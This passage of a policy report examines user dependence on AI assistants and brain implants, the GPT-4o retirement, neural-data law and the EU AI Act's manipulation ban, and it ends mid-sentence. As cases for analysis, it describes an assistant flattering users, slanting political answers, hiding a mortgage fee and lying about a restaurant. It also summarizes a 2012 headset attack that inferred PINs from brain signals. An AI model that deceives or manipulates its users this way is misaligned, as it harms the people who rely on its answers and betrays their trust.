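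According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their customised assistants until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else. Software developers can still use some versions, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says these will disappear in January 2027. But Wu found that OpenAI withdrew the developers' version closest to the one in ChatGPT four days after the February retirement, and has never offered a fixed copy of it.

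Some users grieved when they lost GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cites a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend of the heart and described crying all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment, and 13 percent described relying on the model for work or similar tasks. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another said losing a creative partner without notice was a huge blow to business.

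Wu's much larger collection contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 percent said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3 percent of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post under a protest hashtag, so they provide little evidence about the many users who may have switched without complaint.

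The protesters may also have been wrong about what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common complaint that later models were colder and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model good at emotional attunement could lead its users to fight its retirement. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and it listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. If GPT-4o was bad for some of the people who loved it, removing it may have been in their interest. Even so, OpenAI made that judgement for them, and it benefited from having fewer old models to run.

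The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other people could run it. Users would then no longer depend on OpenAI's decisions, but the company could not withdraw the model if it turned out to harm people.

### Losing a chatbot and losing an implant

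| | Argus II | NeuroVista | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Spare parts for the external equipment only | Would take another operation and a new company | OpenAI reversed the first removal within about a day |
| Substitutes | No ready replacement for the implant | No comparable warning device | Many assistants, though some users rejected them |
| Notice | None when support collapsed | Advice to have the implant removed | None in 2025, about two weeks in 2026 |
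| Bodily risk | Surgery to remove it, and uncertainty about scans | Surgery, then seizures without warning | No direct physical risk, but distress for some |

The implants were far harder to replace. In July 2026 Science Corp. got permission to sell a different retinal implant in Europe, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*. But that implant treats geographic atrophy, a different disease from the one the Argus II was for, and any new implant would require another operation.

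The chatbot case involved many more people and a company in no danger of closing. Second Sight and NeuroVista stopped supporting their devices because they had run out of money, not to exploit their users' dependence. OpenAI, by contrast, chose when to remove GPT-4o and who could keep it longer. A provider that wanted to exploit dependence would need to be in OpenAI's position, with the service still running and users still paying.

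### What a user who can't leave will accept

A simple model shows how much worse a provider can make its service before a dependent user leaves:

largest loss a user will accept per month = monthly advantage over the best rival + (cost of switching ÷ months of expected use)

Suppose the woman with the mortgage could get an equally good assistant for the same price, but would need 20 hours to teach it about her finances and habits. If she values her time at $15 an hour, switching costs her $300. Over two years, she would rather accept a loss of up to $12.50 a month than switch. Leggett had no rival implant to switch to, so the most she would accept losing was the implant's full value to her.

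The provider can take that $12.50 through a higher price, more adverts, looser privacy terms or slanted answers. Slanted answers differ from the rest because a user may not notice them, and she counts only the losses she notices. A provider that hides the slant well therefore doesn't need her to be dependent. Dependence starts to matter when she finds out, for example, that her assistant favours one lender. She may still keep it because it has details of her salary and debts that a new one would lack.

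Knowing about the slant may not protect a user who depends on the service. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, people who received a warning shifted their views as much as people who didn't. A dependent user could therefore keep absorbing a slant that she knows about and dislikes. This is the most direct way that the power to withdraw a service can change beliefs, and the provider never has to threaten anyone.

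In many markets, customers who can leave partly protect those who can't, because a company that offers everyone the same terms has to satisfy the ones who might leave. But an assistant can treat each user differently, so its provider could give careful, neutral answers to someone who is trying out a rival and slanted ones to someone who has relied on the assistant for five years.

There is some evidence that people resist providers they depend on. Doerr publicly called Second Sight a "lousy company" while he still needed its help. GPT-4o's users protested so strongly in August 2025 that OpenAI gave way. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (complaining in order to change things), and suggests that these users chose voice because exit seemed impossible. But voice failed six months later, once OpenAI could say that nearly everyone had moved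 to newer models.

### Does an assistant's memory trap its user?

Brcic (2025) argues in *The Memory Wars* that stored memory will tie people to an assistant more tightly than anything technology companies have sold before, so that leaving would feel like a "cognitive amputation". Older networks became more valuable as more people joined, while Brcic thinks an assistant becomes more valuable as it learns more about one person. Brcic also thinks this value rises faster than the amount stored, because the assistant can connect one memory with another.

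A set of *n* memories contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible connections grows fast, from 4,950 for 100 memories to 499,500 for 1,000. But most pairs are useless. The date when a woman's mortgage ends is worth connecting with her salary, but hardly with her shoe size. It seems just as likely that the first fifty facts provide most of the value and the next thousand add little. Brcic cites his own preference for the assistant he has used most, and acknowledges that researchers still need to measure how value grows and how much users lose by switching.

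Existing export tools count against the strongest version of his claim. ChatGPT lets users download their conversations, and Anthropic's Claude can import memories from a rival. The user asks her old assistant to write out what it has stored about her, then pastes the answer into the new one. This takes minutes and would considerably reduce the 20 hours in the example. If only two hours of corrections remained, the provider could take $1.25 a month from her instead of $12.50.

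But the tools don't move everything. The old assistant's summary may leave things out, and the user would notice only if she remembered them herself. The download is a long record of what was said, which the new assistant still has to turn into useful notes. It also won't include the old model's manner, or whatever the provider has learned about how best to keep her as a customer.

The retirement of GPT-4o was a rough test of which of these matters most. OpenAI kept people's old conversations and continued them with newer models, so users lost the model but not their history. Many still felt that they had lost someone. In Wu's sample, 37 percent of the posts that gave reasons cited trust or the relationship and 31 percent cited the model's style, while only 11 percent cited personalised support and shared history. This suggests that portable memory would have done little for the person who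 missed Rui. It doesn't prove that losing the history would have been painless, because people complain less about what they haven't lost.

A good experiment would take people about to change assistants, transfer the stored memory for a random half of them, and record how long each group takes to become as productive as before. If both groups took equally long, Brcic's worry would be mostly misplaced. Wu cites research on online brokers in which switching costs varied widely between companies, so a single average for all assistants might also be misleading.

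### What would protect users, and at what price

The most direct remedy for abandoned implants is to make companies set aside money for support before they implant anything. If ten people earning $150,000 a year could have kept the Argus II going, ten years of support would have cost $15 million, or about $43,000 for each of 350 users. That $15 million is also the most that ClearOne hopes to raise for Orion. A rule like this might have stopped the Argus II from being developed, which would have prevented the harm to its users. It might also have stopped NeuroVista from starting the trial that gave Leggett her two good years. A smaller fund of about $4,300 per user could pay one person to answer doctors' questions for ten years, and that person would at least have told Doerr whether he could have the scan. Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have a general requirement to set up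 either kind of fund.

Published specifications would cost less. A company could deposit its designs, software and safety data with a third party, which would release them if support ended. Other engineers could then make new glasses and processing units, though they couldn't repair an implant inside an eye. Investors could lose money, because the designs may be all a company has left to sell when it runs out of cash, as was largely the case at Second Sight. Publishing software can also help attackers. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* raises the more basic question of whether a manufacturer should keep its property rights in a device that has become part of someone's body. No general law seems to require companies to deposit their designs for implants.

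Lawmakers have gone further on notice. Since January 2025, an EU rule has required makers of medical devices to give six months' warning before they stop supplying a device, if stopping could seriously harm patients. Makers must warn authorities, hospitals and others in the supply chain, who have to pass the warning on. The rule allows exceptions and concerns supply more than support for implants already in use. A company close to bankruptcy may not know six months ahead that it will fail, and announcing the danger could frighten off investors who might save it. OpenAI had no such excuse for short notice. Digital Matters reported the January 2027 shutdown for developers almost three months ahead, while ordinary ChatGPT users had about two weeks' notice.

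Brcic wants governments to require full portability of an assistant's memory. The EU's data protection law has given people a right to take their data elsewhere since 2018, but that right covers the data they provided, not the conclusions a company has drawn about them, which may be the most useful part. A complete transfer would also carry risks, because a single file with years of someone's worries would be valuable to a thief and would immediately give the new provider knowledge that the old one took years to collect.

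In 2024 a group led by the neurologist Michael Okun published a consensus definition of abandonment for patients with implanted neurological devices. It covers failing to give patients proper information before they consent, to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's stated lifetime, or to deal with urgent safety needs. Second Sight's conduct fits this definition well. The group said that whether a failed trial such as NeuroVista's counts as abandonment depends on the circumstances. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, sponsors should plan before a trial for participants who will still need the treatment afterwards. But neither document is law, and Cassinadri and Ienca still describe a regulatory gap.

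Assistants have no equivalent definition. OpenAI's customers kept their accounts, their conversations and access to a newer model, so by most ordinary standards the company didn't abandon them. A user who thought of ChatGPT as the service would probably agree, but one who had spent a year talking to Rui would disagree.

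## Who controls neural data, from a Chilean court case to new laws

A provider may still have everything it recorded about a customer after she leaves or the service ends. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete its recordings of one man's brain activity. At least six US states have since passed laws on neural data, meaning recordings of activity in the nervous system and what companies infer from them. Most of these laws give users some control over recordings from a headband, but much less control when a company draws the same conclusions from their pulse or chat history.

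### Girardi v. Emotiv

The man was Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to initiate Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment on brain activity. Context reports that he bought Emotiv's Insight to test the amendment. The Insight is a wireless headband with sensors that pick up the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Emotiv advertises that the headband can detect stress, relaxation and excitement, according to BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023).

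According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), the plaintiff received the headband in March 2022 and opened an account on Emotiv's cloud service, for which he had to accept the company's terms. He then installed a program on his computer and had to accept the terms again. Emotiv stored all his recordings in its cloud. He couldn't export a copy because he had the free licence, not the paid "PRO" one.

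Girardi complained of risks such as hacking, resale and surveillance, and said Emotiv kept brain data for research even after users closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that these dangers were hypothetical, that he had expressly agreed to the processing, and that he had never asked for deletion. It also said its research data were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chilean privacy law doesn't cover.

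The judges relied on the 2021 amendment, which requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. They found violations of the constitutional rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy. Their reasoning about research is probably the part that other courts could use most easily. Chilean law requires specific consent for scientific research on people, and the judges held that accepting a device's terms of use doesn't count as that consent, even if the data is later made anonymous.

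Girardi got less than he requested. He wanted Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight headband until it did. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headband. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the health authority concluded in 2024 that Insight fell outside its ordinary powers because Emotiv didn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment. The authority had told the court much the same before the judgment.

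A bill that would turn the amendment into detailed rules has passed the Senate, but in April 2026 a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it. Chile therefore has a constitutional principle and a deletion order, but no regulator with clear responsibility for a consumer headband. The court also did not decide whether the amendment protects a stress score that software calculates from the recordings. A company may learn more from such a score than from the raw signal.

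Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, call the ruling the world's first judgment on neural data. They doubt that Emotiv's research data were anonymous, since the company never explained what would stop someone from linking the data to a user again. But nobody showed that Emotiv had misused Girardi's recordings, and some scholars think the court could have reached much the same result under ordinary privacy law.

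### What a headband can give away

*On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published in 2012 by Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, describes the best-known attempt to extract secrets through a consumer headset. The researchers imagined a malicious app, which they called "brain spyware". Emotiv, a headset maker, gave outside developers on its app store the raw brain signal and full control over what appeared on the screen. The signal tends to peak about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something meaningful to them, so an app could flash a series of pictures and look for the strongest reaction.

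The researchers tried this on 28 computer-science students wearing an Emotiv headset. In one test, each student memorised a random PIN and expected to enter its first digit later. Each digit from 0 to 9 then flashed up 16 times, and software ranked the digits by the student's reaction. Its first guess was right about 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. In another test, the screen asked for the student's month of birth and then flashed the names of the months. The best software picked the right month almost 60 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent by chance. The researchers also tried to identify students' banks from logos, but this failed because the students recognised all the logos. Pictures of cash machines worked better, revealing the right bank almost 30 percent of the time.

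The birth-month result can't be luck, but the PIN result is weaker than it sounds. A fifth of the 28 students is five or six people. Guessing would get the first digit right for at least five of them in about one experiment in seven, and for at least six in about one in eighteen. If every digit were as easy to guess as the first, the software would get a whole four-digit PIN right on the first try about once in 625 times (0.2⁴). The students were also sitting still and following instructions. *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that an attacker can recover part of a PIN this way, but found that recovering all of it remained hard.

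The attack works only if the same party reads the signal and chooses what the user sees. An outside app had to trick its way into that position, but a provider that sold both a headband and an assistant would already be in it.

EEG is still far from reading sentences. In 2025, researchers at Meta and partner institutions had volunteers type short sentences they had just memorised, and trained software to reconstruct the text from their brain activity. The software got 32 percent of the characters wrong with a magnetic scanner, which needs a shielded room, and 67 percent wrong with an EEG cap, even though the cap was better than anything most consumers would wear.

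Headbands do better with broad states, especially sleep. In a 2020 test of one sleep headband, its software agreed with the consensus of human experts about 84 percent of the time, nearly as often as the individual experts did. Scores for attention or stress are more doubtful, partly because they are harder to check well. None of these measurements comes close to revealing a specific belief, such as whether someone trusts her bank.

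A brain recording may reveal more in the future than it does today. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues compare stored brain data to tissue samples that hospitals collected before anyone could identify a donor from them. Genetic testing later made identification possible, even though the samples hadn't changed. This is a good reason to give people a right to deletion now, even if their recordings are currently nearly useless to a company.

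### Thirty privacy policies

Emotiv's terms were fairly typical of the industry. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) reviewed the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to the public online. All three worked for or with the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain. Rafael Yuste, who chairs the foundation, also led the laboratory that made mice react to stripes that weren't there.

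They concluded that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to their customers' neural data, with no meaningful limits. On sharing and selling, their headline figures need some unpacking:

- **Sharing:** Twenty companies said that they could share personal information with third parties in some circumstances, one said that it couldn't, and nine were unclear. The review adds the unclear ones to the twenty and concludes that 29 "can and may" transfer data.
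- **Selling:** Two companies implied that they sold data, four said that they didn't, and 24 said nothing. The review's statement that over 85 percent could apparently sell data counts silence as permission.

The count measures what companies' policies leave them free to do. This is reasonable because silence may well amount to permission where no law forbids a sale, but the number of companies that actually sell brain data could be close to zero. The gaps in the policies are better evidence. Only 13 companies mentioned neural data, and only 14 explicitly gave customers a right to delete their data. Twelve warned that data might pass to a new owner if the company was sold, which would have mattered to Second Sight's customers. The review dates from April 2024, before any of the American laws took effect.

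### The laws compared

Most of the American laws add neural data to the "sensitive" categories in an existing privacy law, so companies need more permission to use it. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the definitions in the first four states' laws. The table adds the later laws and the main national and international texts.

| Law or text | What it covers | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
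|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Signals from the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, if a company uses them to identify someone | Express consent; a further choice before disclosure; deletion | In force since August 2024 |
| California | The same signals, but no inferences from non-neural information | Deletion; extra limits when a company uses the data to infer characteristics | In force since January 2025 |
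| Montana | The same signals, but not physical effects such as breathing rate | Express consent for collection, marketing, research and disclosure; deletion | In force since October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Signals from the brain and spinal cord only | Limits on processing; consent for sale or targeted advertising | In force since July 2026 |
| Vermont, neurological rights | Neural privacy and protection from manipulation of brain activity | No duties for companies | In force since May 2026 |
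| Vermont, privacy law | Neural data as sensitive data | Consent and a reasonable need for the data | Takes effect in January 2028 |
| Delaware | Neural data, and inferences that reveal any sensitive category | Consent and a reasonable need; strict limits on sale | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| MIND Act (US Congress) | Neural data and related data | A study by the Federal Trade Commission | Proposed, not passed |
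| UNESCO recommendation | Neural data, and other data that reveal mental states | Asks governments to protect both | Adopted in November 2025, not binding |
| Chinese ethics guidelines | BCI research | Informed consent, ethical review and privacy | Issued in February 2024, guidance only |

The laws in force cover less than they appear to. Colorado's applies only to data that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification, and Victory points out that hardly anybody uses neural data for that. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls Montana's rules the most extensive of the first four. But Montana added them to its genetic privacy law, which applies to companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. A company that sells only brain-sensing headbands might therefore be exempt, perhaps because nobody noticed that the law's old definition of a covered company excluded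 it.

California considered going further with a bill on brain-computer interfaces. It would have required companies to use the data only for the purpose for which they collected it and to delete it afterwards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025). The bill failed in February 2026, and the state has since turned to employers. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) described a proposal on neurotechnology at work. The title of a November note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Breaks New Ground in Regulating Neural Data Collection*, suggests that some version of that proposal has become law.

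Vermont's is the only one of these state laws to recognise a right to protection from manipulation. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) covers "unauthorized access to or manipulation of an individual's brain activity". The original bill would have let people sue companies, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The final version doesn't define neurotechnology and gives an advisory council until January 2027 to propose definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) notes that the law places no specific obligations on businesses, so Vermonters currently have no obvious way to use this right.

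Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but only case by case. The main federal health-privacy law applies to medical settings, so it doesn't cover most consumer devices. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators proposed in September 2025, would require the Commission to study the gaps and report to Congress. Even if it passed, it wouldn't immediately restrict any company, and the bill lapses in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

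The UNESCO recommendation and the Chinese guidelines are broader but not directly binding. UNESCO's text warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The Chinese guidelines advise researchers against BCIs that weaken people's ability to make decisions or blur their sense of self, at least until society has accepted such devices. That advice is closer to the concern about providers manipulating users than anything in the American privacy laws. China's general privacy law, which is binding, requires separate consent for sensitive personal information. It doesn't name neural data, though recordings that reveal someone's health would probably qualify.

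### One fear, three sources

A company could find out in three ways whether the woman with the mortgage is afraid of losing her house. Her headband might record a strong reaction whenever the word "repossession" appears on the screen. Her watch might record a rise in her pulse at the same moment. Or she might have asked her assistant at two in the morning what happens to people who miss a payment.

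In Connecticut, the headband recording is neural data because it measures brain activity. Nerves help control her pulse, but her pulse data doesn't count because the watch doesn't measure her brain or spinal cord. Montana excludes the physical effects of nerve activity, which presumably include a pulse. California's definition covers nerves outside the brain, so a lawyer could argue that it includes the watch data, but the company would reply that it had measured her heart and inferred the rest.

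Her messages don't count as neural data in any of the three states. General privacy law still treats them as personal data, which she can ask to see or delete. But the special rules for brain data don't apply to what the company infers from them, even though they are by far the best evidence. The headband shows that something about the word got her attention, but in her messages she explains what she is afraid of and why.

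Delaware's new law partly closes this gap. According to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), it treats an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to reveal a sensitive category. If the company concluded from her messages that she had an anxiety disorder, that would count, because health is on the list. If it concluded only that repossession frightens her, which is what a manipulative lender would want to know, that probably wouldn't count, because an ordinary fear is not a listed category.

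### Does brain data need special protection?

Supporters of special protection for neural data, such as Genser and colleagues, argue that brain recordings are unlike any other data because the brain produces all mental activity. A better argument is that people have less control over what their brain activity reveals. They can choose what they type and keep a thought to themselves, but the students in the 2012 experiment couldn't choose whether their brains reacted to the month of their birth. People also can't replace their brain activity after a leak, as they could a password.

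Critics answer that the inference matters, whatever its source. Victory argues that a company working out someone's emotional state from her heart rate, breathing and speech is no different in practice from reading it off her nervous system, and may be more revealing. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) accepts that protecting neural data is necessary but thinks it far from sufficient, since so much other data reveals mental activity. Other critics think existing rights to privacy and mental integrity already cover the brain, so new "neurorights" add little.

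Critics also complain that the warnings go beyond what the science supports. Genser and colleagues wrote in 2024 that implants could already "accurately decode language and emotions" and that wearable devices were starting to do some of this. The claim about implants is roughly right for attempted speech, but the claim about wearables is generous, given that an EEG cap got two-thirds of the characters wrong a year later. Yuste told Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, that some of the criticism is "poorly informed".

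On present evidence, the critics are right about where most of the risk is. An assistant's chat history reveals far more than a headband does, and hundreds of millions of people have such a history. But a rule about inferences is harder to write and enforce. An inspector can see that a company sells a headband and ask for its consent forms, whereas an inference may exist only inside a model or in the wording of a reply. A very broad rule would also cover trivial cases. Victory points out that typing involves the nervous system, so a loose definition could count every keystroke as neural data.

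Politics may favour the narrow approach too. California's law passed by 38 votes to 0 and 76 to 0, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), the Neurorights Foundation's testimony to Vermont's legislature. Few companies sell headbands, so few had much to lose, while a ban on inferring people's moods would affect the whole advertising industry. Delaware's law also passed easily, which suggests that legislators can protect both brain recordings and some inferences if they keep to a list of categories.

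### A provider that knows very little

Suppose the strictest of these laws applied to the woman with the mortgage, and she refused every consent and had her old messages deleted. The provider could no longer look up that she lies awake worrying about her house, which would make it harder to frighten her into the five-year rate. This would help her, but she would still have to send her question to get an answer, and in the persuasion experiments, having personal information about people made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

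Data laws restrict what a provider may collect, keep, infer and pass on, but they generally don't govern what it puts in an answer. If a lender pays the provider to recommend the lender's five-year rate and leave out the fee for leaving early, the provider can do this to every customer who asks, without knowing anything about them.

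## Rules and designs meant to stop a provider from manipulating users

Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. The ban could cover an assistant that steers users into large financial losses, but probably not one that slightly favours its owner's politics, because no individual user would suffer significant harm. Some researchers want the law to require providers to be loyal to their users, and want a second AI system to check the provider's assistant, but the provider might control the second system too. Running a model on the user's own computer removes more of the provider's power than any other measure, though the model keeps whatever leanings its developer trained into it.

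### The four conditions of the EU's ban

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had it widened to manipulative and deceptive ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four conditions must all hold:

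1. Someone puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

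The European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets these terms in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the terms mean.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* points out that many scientists doubt subliminal images and sounds have much effect. But the Commission also lists misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. The mortgage assistant did something close to this when it talked about repossession and left out the fee.

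Manipulation can break the rule even if nobody intended it. The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the human feedback used to train it. But if the manipulation is incidental, the provider does not break the rule as long as it took appropriate precautions. A regulator examining the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would therefore have asked whether OpenAI's tests, none of which measured flattery, were good enough.

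Warning users doesn't automatically make a technique legal either. *Recital 29* (European Commission), part of the law's preamble, covers techniques that people know about but can't resist. This fits the experiments with biased writing assistants, in which warnings didn't help.

The third condition concerns behaviour, so a changed belief matters only if it affects what someone does. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) urged lawmakers to include preferences too, because preferences and behaviour influence each other, but the final text refers only to behaviour. The Commission narrows the gap a little by counting interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of an impaired decision. The ban still would not apply if an assistant convinced someone of a falsehood that she never acted on.

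For the fourth condition, the Commission considers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It looks at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up over time.

The preamble also mentions machine-brain interfaces, because they give a company more control over what a person perceives. The Commission's example is a game played with a brain-sensing headset that secretly trains the player's brain to give away information such as bank details. It resembles the 2012 experiment in which researchers tried to extract students' PINs. The example fits this article awkwardly, because the game steals information and doesn't obviously distort a decision. A better example would be a two-way implant that lifted its user's mood whenever a sponsor's investment product appeared, if the user then lost her savings.

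### An assistant that favours its owner's politics

A provider could secretly instruct its assistant to present one party's policies a little more warmly. The assistant would say nothing false, but it would mention fewer of that party's failures.

The instruction would be good evidence of a manipulative technique. The Commission's guidelines allow persuasion that is open about the system's aims and gives people the relevant information, and this assistant does neither. Without the instruction, a regulator would have only the assistant's answers as evidence, and their slant could have come from the model's training text instead.

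Showing that the assistant distorted behaviour would be harder. In experiments by Velez and colleagues, a hidden slant moved opinion only modestly, even when users were already discussing the subject. The Commission excludes minor effects, and a shift in opinion may not change a vote. But a regulator needs to show only that the assistant was likely to distort behaviour, without identifying the voters whose minds changed, and a large enough experiment might show this.

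Harm is the hardest condition to prove. A leaked instruction could prove the technique and an experiment could prove the distortion, but neither would prove that a voter suffered significant harm. A woman who votes for a different party has not lost money or her health, and she may be pleased with her choice. A regulator could argue that swinging an election harms everybody. The Commission gives this argument some support, because it allows for wider harm to society and names elections among the contexts where serious consequences are likely. But it also says that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant" in each case, and that regulators should read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

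The ban therefore works better against serious harm to a few people than against a slight influence on millions. If the mortgage assistant hid a 3 percent early repayment fee on a €200,000 loan, the woman could lose €6,000 when she sold her house, and a regulator could cite that figure in its case. EU consumer law would probably help her too, and it doesn't require significant harm. A practice can break that law if it is likely to change an average customer's decision to buy, even if every statement is accurate. The law might also cover the assistant that lied to Otto about liking the Harbour Grill, even though the only harm was one disappointing dinner.

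Consumer law protects people's decisions about what to buy, but not about how to vote. Separate EU rules require a disclosure on political adverts and explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target the adverts. It's less clear that these rules cover the political slant of a provider's owner if nobody paid for it.

### Enforcement by late 2026

Each EU country had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the ban. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Gao adds that the Commission's AI Office now covers banned practices as well as the makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect those makers' models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block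 market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission's first enforcement steps have concerned matters other than manipulation. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes letters that the Commission sent to more than 30 companies on 1 September, asking about safety, security and copyright. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules. The procedure for fines was still a draft that month, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*. Lawmakers have meanwhile extended Article 5, which since 2 December has also banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Unlike the obvious victims of such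 images, users of a slightly biased assistant may never notice that they have something to complain about.

The most useful innovation against hidden bias may be a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, since proof of intent usually has to come from an insider. The ban has a large exception for research before a product's release, so a company can test manipulative techniques in its laboratory. The exception does not cover tests under real-world conditions, so it should not allow a company to try them on paying customers.

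The United States has no equivalent ban, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

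Neither report lists political slant or paid bias in answers among the subjects. The FTC could probably deal with paid bias if it found any. OpenAI has promised that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and a company that secretly broke such a promise would be deceiving its customers in the ordinary legal sense. But a provider that never promised political neutrality would break no promise by slanting its answers. To call that conduct unfair, the FTC would have to show substantial injury, which raises the same difficulty as in Europe. The provider could also argue that the US Constitution protects the political opinions its assistant expresses.

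### Rights over one's own mind

Some scholars want to protect the mind itself, whatever technology is involved. Cognitive liberty is a claimed right to control one's own mind, free of unwanted interference. As the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz describes it, people may alter their own minds with drugs or devices and may refuse to let others alter them.

In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They define mental integrity as protection from unauthorised and harmful manipulation of a person's brain signals. This would cover an attack on a brain implant, but not manipulation by a chatbot, which reaches the brain only through words. Psychological continuity protects a person's personality and sense of identity from changes that others make without consent, even if the changes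 do no other harm. A company would violate it by using a brain stimulator to change a patient's taste in music without consent.

One objection to creating new "neurorights" is that people already have a right to freedom of thought, under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and a later treaty that binds most countries. This right is unusually strong because governments may never interfere with thought itself, though they may restrict speech for good reasons. Bublitz himself has criticised the lists of new neurorights and would prefer to develop existing rights. In her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*, Nita Farahany similarly wants international bodies to update their interpretation of the rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination, which she collectively calls cognitive liberty.

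The objectors are probably right that a new name would add little. But courts have rarely had to decide what counts as interfering with someone's thoughts. The existing right is absolute, which means no public interest can justify violating it. A court will therefore hesitate to find a violation in an advert or a slanted answer, because it would then have to forbid a great deal of ordinary persuasion. A new right would face the same problem if it were equally absolute. Human-rights treaties also mainly bind governments, so a user with a complaint against a company usually needs to rely on an ordinary law. In *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, Elizalde Carranza asks instead how the EU's existing bans apply to brain devices, which seems the more practical question for now.

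### A second AI that checks the first

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally in another person's interest, such as the one a lawyer owes a client. It can be enforced without proving harm, since courts can usually make a lawyer hand over a secret commission even if the client lost nothing. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want to build three such duties into AI systems that interpret brain signals. Loyalty means not putting profit or other people's interests above the user's, and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care means testing and monitoring the system and supporting the user's own choices. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

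Their main reason is that users can't check what such a system does. People can see whether a word they typed is correct, but they may have no way to check whether an implant has inferred their intention correctly. The system may also act within milliseconds, on signals that the user isn't aware of.

The design works as follows:

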